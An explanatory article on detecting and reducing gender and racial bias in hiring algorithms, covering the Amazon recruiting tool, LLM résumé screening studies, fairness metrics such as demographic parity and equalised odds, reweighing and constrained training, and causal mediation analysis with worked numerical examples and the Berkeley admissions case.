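# Causal models for detecting and reducing gender and racial bias in hiring algorithms

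## How hiring algorithms inherit bias, and what a causal graph is

A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants. Many of these programs are trained on the résumés or test results of earlier applicants, together with what happened to those applicants, to find the patterns that best predict the outcome. If the employer favoured men in the past, a program that predicts the employer's choices well will favour men too. Sex and race are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law or ethics forbids basing a hiring decision. Researchers have proposed many ways to find and remove their influence, including methods that use causal models. A causal model describes how the records came about by specifying which variables affected which others, and how strongly. An analyst can use it to trace the routes by which an applicant's sex or race affected the decision,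 and then cut or weaken the unfair ones.

### What the software does and what it learns from

Software now plays a part in every stage of hiring, which *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) divides into sourcing (finding candidates), screening (narrowing the pool), selection (interviews and offers) and evaluation (rating the people hired, which produces data for the next round). Most applicants drop out at the screening stage. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) described a product called Ideal that graded résumés from A to D based on the employer's earlier screening and hiring decisions. Another product, pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played a set of short games, and those below the employer's threshold were automatically rejected. Rieke and Bogen observed that such tools rarely make the decision to hire someone but often automate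 rejections.

Estimates of how common the tools are vary with who is surveyed. In December 2025 SHRM, a US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% said that their human-resources function had adopted AI, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI somewhere in human resources. CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026) describes a poll in which 87% of hiring managers reported using AI in at least one stage of recruitment, most often to screen résumés. The two surveys probably conflict less than they seem to, because a manager who drafts a job advertisement with a chatbot counts towards the 87% even if the company has not adopted any AI tools.

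The training data matters more here than the format of the score. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviews the websites of 18 vendors of screening assessments. Eight vendors built assessments from data on the client's past and current employees, and vendors generally let the client choose which outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. These outcomes don't exist for people the client rejected, so a program trained this way starts with no evidence of how they would have done. Job platforms have far more data, but of a weaker kind, such as clicks, applications and messages. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) points out that a missing application is ambiguous. The person may not have seen the advertisement, wanted the job or expected to be accepted, or may have been unsuitable.

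Sex and race get into these records in several ways. Fabris and colleagues note that supervisors' stereotypes can lower the ratings of women and Black employees, which makes the recorded outcomes wrong (researchers call this label bias). Career gaps count against applicants, and women have more of them because they do more caregiving. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer who wanted workers to stay longer and found that distance from work predicted length of stay better than any other variable. Distance also correlated strongly with race. The data could have been accurate, since a long commute may well make people quit, so correcting errors would not remove the racial pattern. Models can also rely on traits with no obvious connection to the job. One résumé-screening company discovered that its model treated the name Jared and high-school lacrosse as strong signs of success.

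Since 2023, language models have made it possible for employers to score résumés without any hiring records. The recruiter puts the job description and the résumé into a prompt and asks for an assessment. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) includes a prompt that tells Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to act as an expert in matching freelancers with projects and asks for the probability of hiring. Castleman and Shen (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, report that many organisations use general-purpose models in this way without adapting them to the task. They built sets of résumés in which one candidate was deliberately made better qualified, and many models failed to pick that candidate consistently.

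The form of the question also affects how a language model judges a résumé. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 job roles and asked for judgements in six forms: pass or fail, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a qualification-by-qualification rubric, a choice between two candidates, and a ranked list. Numerical scores generally tracked changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When the models compared two candidates, swapping the order of the résumés significantly altered which one they chose. A general-purpose model's associations between sex, race and work come mainly from its training text and later tuning, not from the employer's files. Rieke and Bogen cite earlier research in which language software came to associate African-American names with negative sentiment, and female names with domestic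 work more than with professional jobs.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of inherited bias is a recruiting tool that a team at Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article based on interviews with five people familiar with the project, reports that the tool rated applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular job functions and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. Those résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men.

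By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills, because most applicants had them. They gave higher ratings to applicants who used verbs more typical of male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

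Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the offending terms, but its engineers could not be sure that the models would not find other ways of sorting the candidates. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because the models also recommended unqualified people for all manner of jobs. Dastin's sources described the results as close to random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is therefore weak evidence of harm to actual applicants, but better evidence of the limits of neutralising a few terms, because the engineers could not tell how the models were using the rest of the 50,000.

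### One small graph

In a simplified, made-up example, an employer has considered 1,000 applicants, half of them men and half women. Its records contain each applicant's gender, whether they studied computer science, and whether the employer hired them.

| Group | Applicants | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, computer science | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Men, other subjects | 200 | 40 | 20% |
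| **All men** | **500** | **190** | **38%** |
| Women, computer science | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Women, other subjects | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| **All women** | **500** | **80** | **16%** |

The hiring rates differ by 22 percentage points. Men more often studied computer science, which the employer rewards, and men also did better than women with the same kind of degree. A causal graph puts both facts in one picture. Its nodes are variables and its arrows run from direct causes to effects, with no loops:

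Gender → Major → Hired

Gender → Hired

Major is a mediator in this graph, a variable on a path from the protected attribute to the decision. The direct arrow from Gender to Hired represents every influence of gender that does not pass through the major, such as a recruiter's prejudice on reading a first name or something that happened in an interview. An influence is "direct" only relative to the variables in the graph. If a node for interview scores is added, part of the influence that arrow represents may move to a new indirect path.

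The graph gives the arrows but not their strength. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which yields its value from its direct causes and chance. Write Gender as 1 for men and 0 for women, Major as 1 for computer science and 0 otherwise, and let U and V be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each applicant. Two equations then reproduce the table:

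Major = 1 if U is below 0.2 + 0.4 × Gender, and 0 otherwise

Hired = 1 if V is below 0.1 + 0.3 × Major + 0.1 × Gender, and 0 otherwise

So a woman has a 20% chance of having studied computer science, and a man has a 60% chance. A man with a computer science degree has a hiring chance of 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 50%, as in the table. Real applications estimate such numbers from data. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022), a tool for editing biased data sets, models each numerical variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes, and the weight on each arrow measures the strength of that cause. The arrows are an assumption about the data-generating process, the real sequence of causes behind the applicants' features and the recorded decisions, and the table does not prove that they are right.

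The equations let us calculate the effect of an intervention, which the table alone does not. We fix one variable from outside, leave the other equations alone, and recompute. Suppose every applicant had studied computer science. We replace the first equation with Major = 1 for everyone. Men then have a 50% chance of being hired and women 40%, so the employer would hire 45% of the whole pool. In the records, the employer hired 190 of the 400 applicants who studied computer science, or 47.5%. The observed rate is higher because three-quarters of those 400 are men, and the employer favors men over women with the same major. For the other subjects, the observed rate is lower, at 13.3% compared with 15% under the intervention. Gender is a confounder, a common cause of major and hiring that distorts the association between them. Changing the major changes the hiring rate by 30 percentage points,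 while comparing the two groups in the records gives a difference of 34.2.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about the protected attribute and has little or no bearing on the job. A first name is the standard example, and the word "women's" on an Amazon applicant's résumé worked the same way. An applicant's major is a less clear case, because it carries information about gender and presumably also about programming ability.

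### Deleting the gender column

Trying to prevent bias by removing the protected attribute before training is known as "fairness through unawareness". Ferrara (2026) rejects this approach in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* because other features still encode the attribute. Ghai and Mueller give the example of a postcode that stands in for race.

In the worked example, removing the gender column leaves the major as the only input, so the best prediction is the hiring rate for each kind of degree: 47.5% for computer science and 13.3% for everything else. Two applicants with the same degree now get the same score, which is an improvement on the records. But 60% of the men get the higher score and only 20% of the women do, so the average prediction is 33.8% for men and 20.2% for women, a gap of 13.7 points.

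Most of that gap, 12 points, reflects the difference in degrees at the major's true effect of 30 points. The remaining 1.7 points arise because the model's premium for computer science is 34.2 points, which is more than the degree's true effect for any applicant. The premium is too high because men studied computer science more often, so when the gender column was deleted, some of the old preference for men became part of the weight on the major.

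Ranking applicants by score widens the gap between men and women. Suppose the employer fills the same 270 places with the highest scorers, breaking ties by lot. All 400 computer scientists score above everyone else, so all 270 places go to them, and on average three-quarters go to men. The employer selects 40.5% of the men and 13.5% of the women, a gap of 27 points, compared with 22 in its own record. The gap widens because the cut-off turns moderate differences in predicted probability into yes-or-no decisions. A model that kept the gender column would produce an even wider gap, because its top 270 would all be men with computer science degrees.

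Developers can also drop the features that track gender. Raghavan and colleagues found that HireVue and pymetrics removed or down-weighted features highly correlated with a protected attribute when a test showed unequal results, and that the vendors described the loss of accuracy as small. The loss may be small when a model has hundreds of features. In the worked example, the major is the only feature to drop, and without it every applicant scores 27%. This removes the gap, but the model can no longer distinguish between applicants.

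## Equalising outcomes between groups by reweighting or constraints

An analyst can also reduce the 22-point gap in the worked example directly, without addressing its causes. The analyst measures the rates at which the system selects men and women, then changes the training data, the training procedure or the final decisions until the two rates are closer.

An advantage of equalising selection rates is that they can be measured without a causal graph, so nobody has to justify assumptions about what causes what. Anyone who has the decisions and the applicants' gender can compare the rates, even if the software is secret. Comparing outcomes can also reveal the effect of proxies that nobody thought of. At Amazon, comparing the ratings of men and women would have revealed a gap whichever résumé terms produced it. Nor does the comparison assume that past hiring decisions were right, which matters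 if prejudiced recruiters made them.

US regulators have long screened for discrimination in this way. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) quotes the "four-fifths rule" of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. Under the rule, the selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 on rescinding interpretive parts of the guidelines that contain the rule, although other agencies could continue to apply them. The EEOC also wants to stop collecting yearly reports on the demographics of private employers' workforces (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). Those reports cover employees,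 not applicants, but outsiders would have less data to check without them.

### Three measures

The parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. For the employer in the worked example it is 38% − 16%, or 22 percentage points. A gap of zero is called demographic parity. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) measures discrimination by this difference, partly because it gives the size of the disparity, whereas a significance test only gives evidence that there is one.

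The four-fifths ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 16/38, or 0.42, which is far below 0.80. An employer can pass the four-fifths rule with a large gap between the rates and fail it with a small one. For example, an employer that accepts 95% of men and 77% of women passes with a gap of 18 percentage points, while one that accepts 2% of men and 1% of women fails with a gap of one point. In the worked example, an employer with 270 places to fill would have to choose at least 120 women and at most 150 men to pass.

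Equalised odds brings in a third quantity, the outcome that the system is supposed to predict. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it as a replacement for demographic parity. Write A for the group, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value. Equalised odds requires that

Equalised odds requires a hiring algorithm to give positive predictions at the same rate to men and women who have the same actual outcome. If A is gender, Y is the actual outcome and Ŷ is the prediction, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

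Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same rate of favourable decisions among people who deserve one (y = 1), and the same rate among people who don't. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only the first condition.

Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to demographic parity, both taken from earlier work. An employer can satisfy it by choosing qualified men and random women, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group. Equalised odds always allows the perfect predictor, which they saw as an advantage. Their main example was lending, where Y records whether a borrower defaulted.

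In hiring records, Y is often the employer's own decision, and then the advantage becomes a serious flaw. A program that copies the worked example's record exactly selects every man and woman the employer hired and none of those it rejected. It therefore satisfies equalised odds perfectly but keeps the whole 22-point gap, including the preference for men over women with the same degree.

The gender-blind model from the previous section, which fills all 270 places at random from the computer scientists, also fails equalised odds. It selects 53% of the men the employer hired but only 34% of the women, because half of those women had studied something else. A model that treats men and women with the same degree alike therefore scores worse on equalised odds than a faithful copy of a prejudiced employer. Hardt and colleagues warned that the target variable might itself be biased and told users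 to choose a reliable one. An employer could use later job performance instead, but would have that data only for the people it hired.

### Reweighing the training data

Kamiran and Calders's method, which they call reweighing, leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more than others in training. The weight of a record depends only on the applicant's group and outcome:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

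The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the worked example, half the applicants are men and the employer hired 27% of all applicants. If hiring were independent of gender, 0.5 × 0.27 = 13.5% of the applicants would be hired men. The actual figure is 19%, so each hired man gets a weight of 13.5/19, or 0.71.

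| Group and outcome | Applicants | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 190 | 135 | 0.71 |
| Women, hired | 80 | 135 | 1.69 |
| Men, rejected | 310 | 365 | 1.18 |
| Women, rejected | 420 | 365 | 0.87 |

After weighting, both groups have a hiring rate of 27%, so the parity gap in the training data is zero. The method is easy to apply, and the fairness software toolkit AIF360 includes it.

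Within each degree, however, women now have the higher weighted hiring rate. Among computer scientists, it is 56% for women and 38% for men, whereas the raw rates were 40% and 50%. For other subjects, the weighted rate is 18% for women and 13% for men. Only 10 points of the original 22-point gap came from the employer's preference for men over women with the same degree. Reweighing removes the whole gap without changing who studied what, so it has to reverse that preference.

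A model trained on the weighted data doesn't necessarily close the gap either. Suppose the model cannot use gender, so it pools men and women with the same degree and predicts a 43% chance of hiring for computer scientists and 16% for everyone else. Men still have computer science degrees more often, so the average prediction is 32% for men and 21% for women, a gap of about 11 points, compared with 13.7 without the weights. The weights make gender independent of the outcome, but the degree still predicts the outcome and gender still predicts the degree. If the employer fills its 270 places with the highest scorers, reweighing doesn't change who is hired, because computer scientists still score highest, and the gap stays at 27 points.

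Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels, which they call massaging. A model ranks the applicants, and the analyst relabels the most promising rejected women as hired and the least promising hired men as rejected. In the worked example, their formula gives 55 swaps on each side. All 55 women would be computer scientists, and 40 of the 55 men would have other degrees. Both groups again end up with 27% hired, but the relabelling makes a computer science degree look even more valuable. A gender-blind model trained on the new labels has a gap of 20 points, which is larger than the gap with the original labels.

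That result comes from having only one feature, which is a strong mediator. In Kamiran and Calders's experiments on real data with a dozen or more features, relabelling did better than reweighing. They used census records to predict who had a high income or a prestigious job, and community data to predict crime. A related method, which duplicates or drops borderline records, cut a decision tree's gap on US census data from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing reduced the gaps less. Agarwal and colleagues later found the same weakness. Reweighted classifiers were as accurate as any others with the same disparity, but the disparity was often still substantial.

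### Constraining the training

Because corrected data can still produce a model with a large gap, Agarwal and colleagues put the limit on the model's own predictions. For demographic parity, their problem is:

minimise err(h), subject to |P(h = 1 | group a) − P(h = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a

Here h is the classifier's yes-or-no answer, err(h) is the share of people for whom that answer differs from the recorded outcome, and ε is the slack the analyst allows. A similar pair of limits, one for each recorded outcome, expresses equalised odds.

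The algorithm reduces this problem to a series of ordinary training runs, hence the name "reductions". It trains a classifier, measures how far the classifier breaks each limit, and adjusts the loss for selecting people from each group. If the classifier selects too many men, selecting a man adds more to the loss in the next run and selecting a woman adds less. The algorithm repeats this many times and returns a random mixture of the classifiers it has trained. Mathematically, this is a game in which one player picks the classifier to minimise the total loss and the other sets the penalties to maximise it. The mixture is close to a point where neither player can gain by changing its choice.

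Agarwal and colleagues proved that this mixture has nearly the lowest error possible within the limits, and they bounded how far it can exceed those limits when applied to new people. For most kinds of classifier, the bound shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a small minority with a hundredth as many applicant records as another group gets a guarantee about ten times looser.

In the worked example, the classifier with the lowest error rejects everyone. It misclassifies only the 270 people the employer hired, and its parity gap is zero, so an analyst also has to fix the number of places. *A Multi-Stage Framework for Bias Detection and Mitigation in AI-Driven Recruitment Systems* (Assafuah, Turner and colleagues, 2026) guards against this problem by requiring its system to select between 12.5% and 37.5% of people.

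With 270 places, the result depends on whether the classifier may use gender when it makes a decision. The reductions method needs gender only during training. But if the degree is the only other feature, a gender-blind classifier can reach exact parity only by ignoring the degree and giving everyone a 27% chance. To reach a four-fifths ratio of 0.80, it can select at most 36% of the computer scientists and must select 21% of everyone else. Because three-quarters of the computer scientists are men, penalising the selection of men makes the classifier less likely to select computer scientists of either gender.

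If the classifier can use gender, it can still rank applicants by degree within each group. Exact parity then means selecting 135 men and 135 women. All 100 women with computer science degrees get a place, along with 35 women from other subjects, but only 135 of the 300 men with computer science degrees (45%) do. If the degree does measure ability to do the job, the employer is rejecting 165 men with computer science degrees while accepting 35 women without one.

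### Adjusting the decisions afterwards

Hardt and colleagues use post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's output without changing the model. For equal opportunity, they give each group its own cut-off score so that the same share of qualified people passes in each group. Equalised odds usually requires some randomness too. A group then has two cut-offs. Everyone above the higher one passes, everyone below the lower one fails, and those in between pass at random with a set probability.

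The table applies several of these rules to the worked example, always with 270 places and a score based on the degree alone. The equal opportunity row treats the employer's past decisions as the true outcome.

| Rule | Men chosen | Women chosen | Parity gap | Ratio | Chance for a male / female computer scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's record | 190 | 80 | 22 points | 0.42 | 50% / 40% |
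| One cut-off, ties by lot | 202.5 | 67.5 | 27 points | 0.33 | 67.5% / 67.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 177 | 93 | 17 points | 0.53 | 59% / 93% |
| Four-fifths ratio | 150 | 120 | 6 points | 0.80 | 50% / 100% |
| Demographic parity | 135 | 135 | 0 | 1.00 | 45% / 100% |

Only the rule in the second row treats male and female computer scientists alike, and it has the largest gap. Every rule that makes the gap smaller than the employer's does so by giving women an advantage over men with the same degree.

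Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores, with race as the protected attribute and failure to pay a debt as the outcome. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the lender's maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds lowers profit because the lender has to judge every group as inaccurately as the group for which the scores are least accurate. Hardt and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a lender that loses money from its own poor predictions has a reason to improve them.

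Post-processing needs no retraining, but it requires each person's protected attribute at the moment of decision. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid this, because an employer may be legally accountable for openly using sex to offset an earlier bias. Post-processing can also leave some women at a disadvantage. Lab Manager's *Algorithms for Hiring* describes a study in which Maria De-Arteaga, Myra Cheng and colleagues predicted people's occupations from 397,340 short biographies and corrected the predictions in various ways. In male-dominated occupations, the women who gained from a correction tended to be those whose biographies most resembled the men's. Female surgeons who used the word "empowerment", which the algorithm associated with women, were less likely to be identified as surgeons. Post-processing did not reduce this pattern, so totals can be equal between men and women while women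 whose writing is more typical of women are still penalised.

### How much accuracy the methods cost

The reported loss of accuracy is usually small. Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighting, relabelling and post-processing on data about incomes, repeat offending, bar exams and occupations. Almost every method reduced the disparity substantially while losing little accuracy, and the reductions method generally matched or beat the others. Post-processing brought disparities to about zero but sometimes made more errors. Errors rose most, in relative terms, on the Dutch census data, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious occupation. Of the tasks tested, this was the closest to hiring.

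Assafuah and colleagues combined reweighing, constrained training and separate cut-offs in a single system meant for recruitment. Before the corrections, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates was between 0.19 and 0.20. Afterwards it was at least 0.80 for all three types of model they tried, and accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. These results are good evidence that the methods can meet a numerical target. But the data came from the 1994 US census, with income standing in for a hiring decision, so the results are weak evidence about the quality of the people an employer would hire.

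"Accuracy" is also an odd measure here, because it means agreement with the old decisions. Kamiran and Calders showed that if a classifier starts as a perfect copy of the records and must fill the same number of places, closing the gap lowers accuracy by a fixed minimum. With two groups of equal size, that minimum is half a point of accuracy for each point of gap. Removing the worked example's 22 points would lower accuracy by at least 11 points, or 110 changed decisions out of 1,000. Some of those changes would undo the employer's prejudice, yet all of them count as errors. Kamiran and Calders accepted that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels are biased, but saw no neutral way to decide which labels were wrong.

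### Two employers with the same rates

They also conceded that requiring a zero gap can be too strict. They argued that if men have had more car accidents than women, an insurer may fairly turn away more men on the basis of their accident records. To apply that reasoning to hiring, an analyst has to know how much of a gap a comparable feature explains, and none of the measures above provides that.

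A second employer with the same 1,000 applicants could ignore gender and hire 60% of the computer scientists and 5% of everyone else. It would also hire 38% of the men and 16% of the women, so its parity gap and four-fifths ratio would be the same as the first employer's, although it never prefers a man to a woman with the same degree. Hardt and colleagues proved a more general version of this point. They described two causal scenarios, one where the best score uses the protected attribute itself and one where it uses only a relevant feature such as income. They showed that every test based on group, outcome and score gives the same result for both.

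Reweighing has the same limitation, since its weights depend only on group and outcome. The second employer's records would get the same four weights as the first's. Women and men among the second employer's computer scientists had equal chances of being hired, but their weighted hiring rates would be 74% for women and 48% for men.

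## Tracing the paths from sex and race to the hiring decision

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference between groups of that size. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Peter Bickel and colleagues examined the admissions figures, and researchers still use the case to argue that nobody can judge a gap without knowing how it arose.

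Each department chose its own students. These are the figures for the six largest:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 60% | 68% | 520 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| **All six** | **44%** | **30%** | **2,651** | **1,835** |

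Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, and men led by only three or four points in the other two. Yet across all six, the men's rate was 14 points higher. About half of the men had applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women had. Most women applied to departments that rejected well over half of the applicants of each sex.

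Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that the disparity began earlier, because upbringing and schooling steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. This explanation doesn't settle whether the gap was fair, because the records don't show why women chose the departments they did. Some departments may have treated women badly, or advertised themselves in ways that put women off. The records also don't include the applicants' qualifications. If the few women who applied to department A were much better qualified than the men, even their 82% admission rate might have been too low. Adjusting for department measures how much of the gap passed through the choice of department, but it can't determine whether the university should answer for that part.

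### Direct and indirect effects

The worked example has the same structure, with the major in place of the department. To split its 22-point gap, we need to imagine an applicant whom the employer treats as a man but who has the major she would have chosen as a woman. Write H(g, M(g′)) for the hiring result when the employer treats the applicant as having gender g, and the major is the one the applicant would have had with gender g′. Let P stand for the share of applicants the employer would then hire. Three effects follow:

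total effect = P(H(man, M(man))) − P(H(woman, M(woman)))

natural direct effect = P(H(man, M(woman))) − P(H(woman, M(woman)))

natural indirect effect = P(H(man, M(man))) − P(H(man, M(woman)))

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the natural direct and indirect effects in 2001. They are called "natural" because each applicant keeps the major he or she would have had as a man or as a woman, rather than one that the analyst assigns to everyone. The two effects add up to the total effect because the term they share cancels.

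In the worked example, 20% of women studied computer science. The employer hires 50% of male computer scientists and 20% of other men. If it hired women at the same rates as men with the same majors, it would hire 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26% of women. It actually hires 16% of women, so the direct effect is 26 − 16 = 10 points. It hires 38% of men, so the indirect effect is 38 − 26 = 12 points.

The second employer from the previous section ignores gender and hires 60% of computer scientists and 5% of everyone else. If it hired women at the rates it hires men with the same majors, it would hire 16% of them, the same share it hires now. Its direct effect is therefore zero, and all 22 points of its gap are indirect. Dividing the gap into direct and indirect effects distinguishes the two employers, even though their selection rates are identical.

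The structural equations give the same answer more quickly. Being a man raises the chance of studying computer science by 0.4, and a computer science degree raises the chance of getting the job by 0.3. The effect along this path is the product, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12 points. The direct arrow adds its own coefficient, 0.1. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a simplified model of Berkeley admissions that works in the same way. Being a man raises the chance of applying to a science department by 0.2, and applying to one raises the chance of admission by 0.7. The model has no direct effect of sex on admission, so the whole 14-point gap comes from this path (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14).

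They then imagine that rejected women sue, and that the women's experts propose another model, in which the committees ignore the department and simply favour men by 14 points. Both models produce the same gap. A court that knew only the gap could not choose between them, although admission rates by department would quickly rule out the experts' version. (Plečko and Bareinboim also measure the indirect effect in the opposite direction, from men to women. In the worked example that gives −12, which they subtract from the direct effect: 10 − (−12) = 22.)

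Multiplying coefficients works only when the effects are additive, and in the real Berkeley figures they aren't. If women had kept their choice of departments but faced men's admission rates, about 30% would have got in, the same share as in fact did, so the direct effect is roughly zero. But if men had kept their choice of departments and faced women's rates, 51% would have got in, compared with the actual 44%, mainly because Department A favoured women by 20 points and far more men than women applied there. The direct effect therefore depends on whose applications we hold fixed. In the worked example it is 10 points either way, because the employer prefers men by 10 points in both kinds of degree.

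An average can also hide discrimination completely. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero, so an auditor who calculated only that average would clear the company. Among the women alone, the effect is 3.6 points in men's favour, because the women in this example tend to be younger. Among young applicants, it is 20 points in men's favour.

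### Gaps that gender did not cause

So far, gender has had no causes in the graph and has been associated with other variables only through its effects, so its total effect equals the observed gap. In a real applicant pool, however, the men may be older than the women even though neither gender nor age causes the other. If the employer prefers older applicants, this age difference adds to the gap.

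Suppose the employer in the worked example also gives applicants over 30 a 20-point advantage, and 60% of the men but only 40% of the women are over 30. Age has no effect on the choice of major. The employer would then hire 50% of the men and 24% of the women, a gap of 26 points. We can get from the women's rate to the men's in three steps:

| Applicants and how the employer treats them | Hiring rate | Change |
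|---|---|---|
| The women, as recorded | 24% | |
| The same women, treated as men | 34% | +10, direct |
| The same women, also with the majors they would have had as men | 46% | +12, indirect |
| The men, as recorded | 50% | +4, spurious |

The last step compares two groups under the same treatment, so any difference between them must come from something other than the effects of gender. Here the difference comes from age and is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

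Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, derived the general formula, which they call the causal explanation formula. With the signs arranged so that all three parts add up, and with "| woman" meaning "among applicants who are in fact women", it is:

observed gap = direct + indirect + spurious, where

direct = P(H(man, M(woman)) | woman) − P(H(woman, M(woman)) | woman)

indirect = P(H(man, M(man)) | woman) − P(H(man, M(woman)) | woman)

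spurious = P(H(man, M(man)) | man) − P(H(man, M(man)) | woman)

Each line is one step in the table. The terms in the middle cancel, leaving the men's recorded rate minus the women's.

*Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that the spurious part comes from causes that precede the protected attribute, whereas direct and indirect effects come after it. An employer could therefore remove every effect of gender and still have a 4-point gap. That gap can still be harmful. If age has no bearing on the job, the employer has a reason to stop using it, whatever its relation to gender.

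Using US census data, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) found that women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and attributed about 16 of those points to the direct effect of sex. That figure may overstate discrimination, because the direct effect includes the effect on pay of any career breaks that the data don't record.

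### The standard fairness model

To draw a full causal graph for a real employer, someone has to decide for every pair of variables whether there is an arrow between them and which way it points. Twenty variables make 190 pairs. Plečko and Bareinboim avoid most of this work with what they call the standard fairness model, which sorts the variables into four groups:

- the protected attribute, such as gender
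- confounders, which are associated with the protected attribute but which it does not affect, such as age
- mediators, which the protected attribute may affect, such as education
- the outcome, such as the hiring decision

Confounders may affect mediators and the outcome, and mediators may affect the outcome. The analyst doesn't need to draw the arrows within each group, because Plečko and Bareinboim proved that those arrows make no difference to the average direct, indirect and spurious effects. The calculation in the worked example suggests why, since it used only the mix of women's majors and the hiring rate for each major. If the records also contained a test score, the calculation would use the mix of majors and scores together, but it wouldn't matter whether the major had affected the score or the reverse.

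The shortcut combines all the mediators into one indirect effect, so an employer that defends the use of majors but not the penalty for career gaps can't separate their effects without a more detailed graph. The model also assumes that no unrecorded common cause links the groups of variables, which is one of several conditions needed to estimate these effects from data.

People can also disagree about which group a variable belongs in. Plečko and Bareinboim give the postcode as an example of a confounder. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, discuss a policing example in which race affects where people live because housing is segregated, which would make the postcode a mediator. If an employer favours applicants who live nearby, the resulting racial gap is spurious under the first grouping and an indirect effect of race under the second.

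### Counterfactual fairness

Measuring the paths leaves open which of them an employer should remove. Kusner and colleagues start from the individual applicant. Their criterion, counterfactual fairness, requires that a decision would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different, with all the consequences of that difference. For a prediction Ŷ, protected attribute A and other features X, the condition is

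P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction this same person would have received with attribute a′.

To check counterfactual fairness, we infer what we can about the person's unrecorded circumstances, change the attribute, and recompute everything that follows from it. In the worked example, the random number U represents whatever inclines an applicant towards computer science. A woman studies it if her U is below 0.2, and a man if his is below 0.6. Each of the 400 women who studied something else has a U between 0.2 and 1, so the probability that she would have studied computer science as a man is one half. The model trained without the gender column scores computer scientists at 47.5% and everyone else at 13.3%, so about 200 of these women would have scored 34 percentage points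 higher as men. The model is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though it gives men and women with the same degree the same score.

A predictor is sure to satisfy the criterion if it uses only things that the protected attribute doesn't affect. The records in the worked example contain nothing of the kind, since gender affects the major. Kusner and colleagues get around this by estimating the hidden U from the major and gender together, and training the model on that. Their algorithm would give these scores:

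| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 45% | 35% |
| Other subjects | 22.5% | 15% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **27%** |

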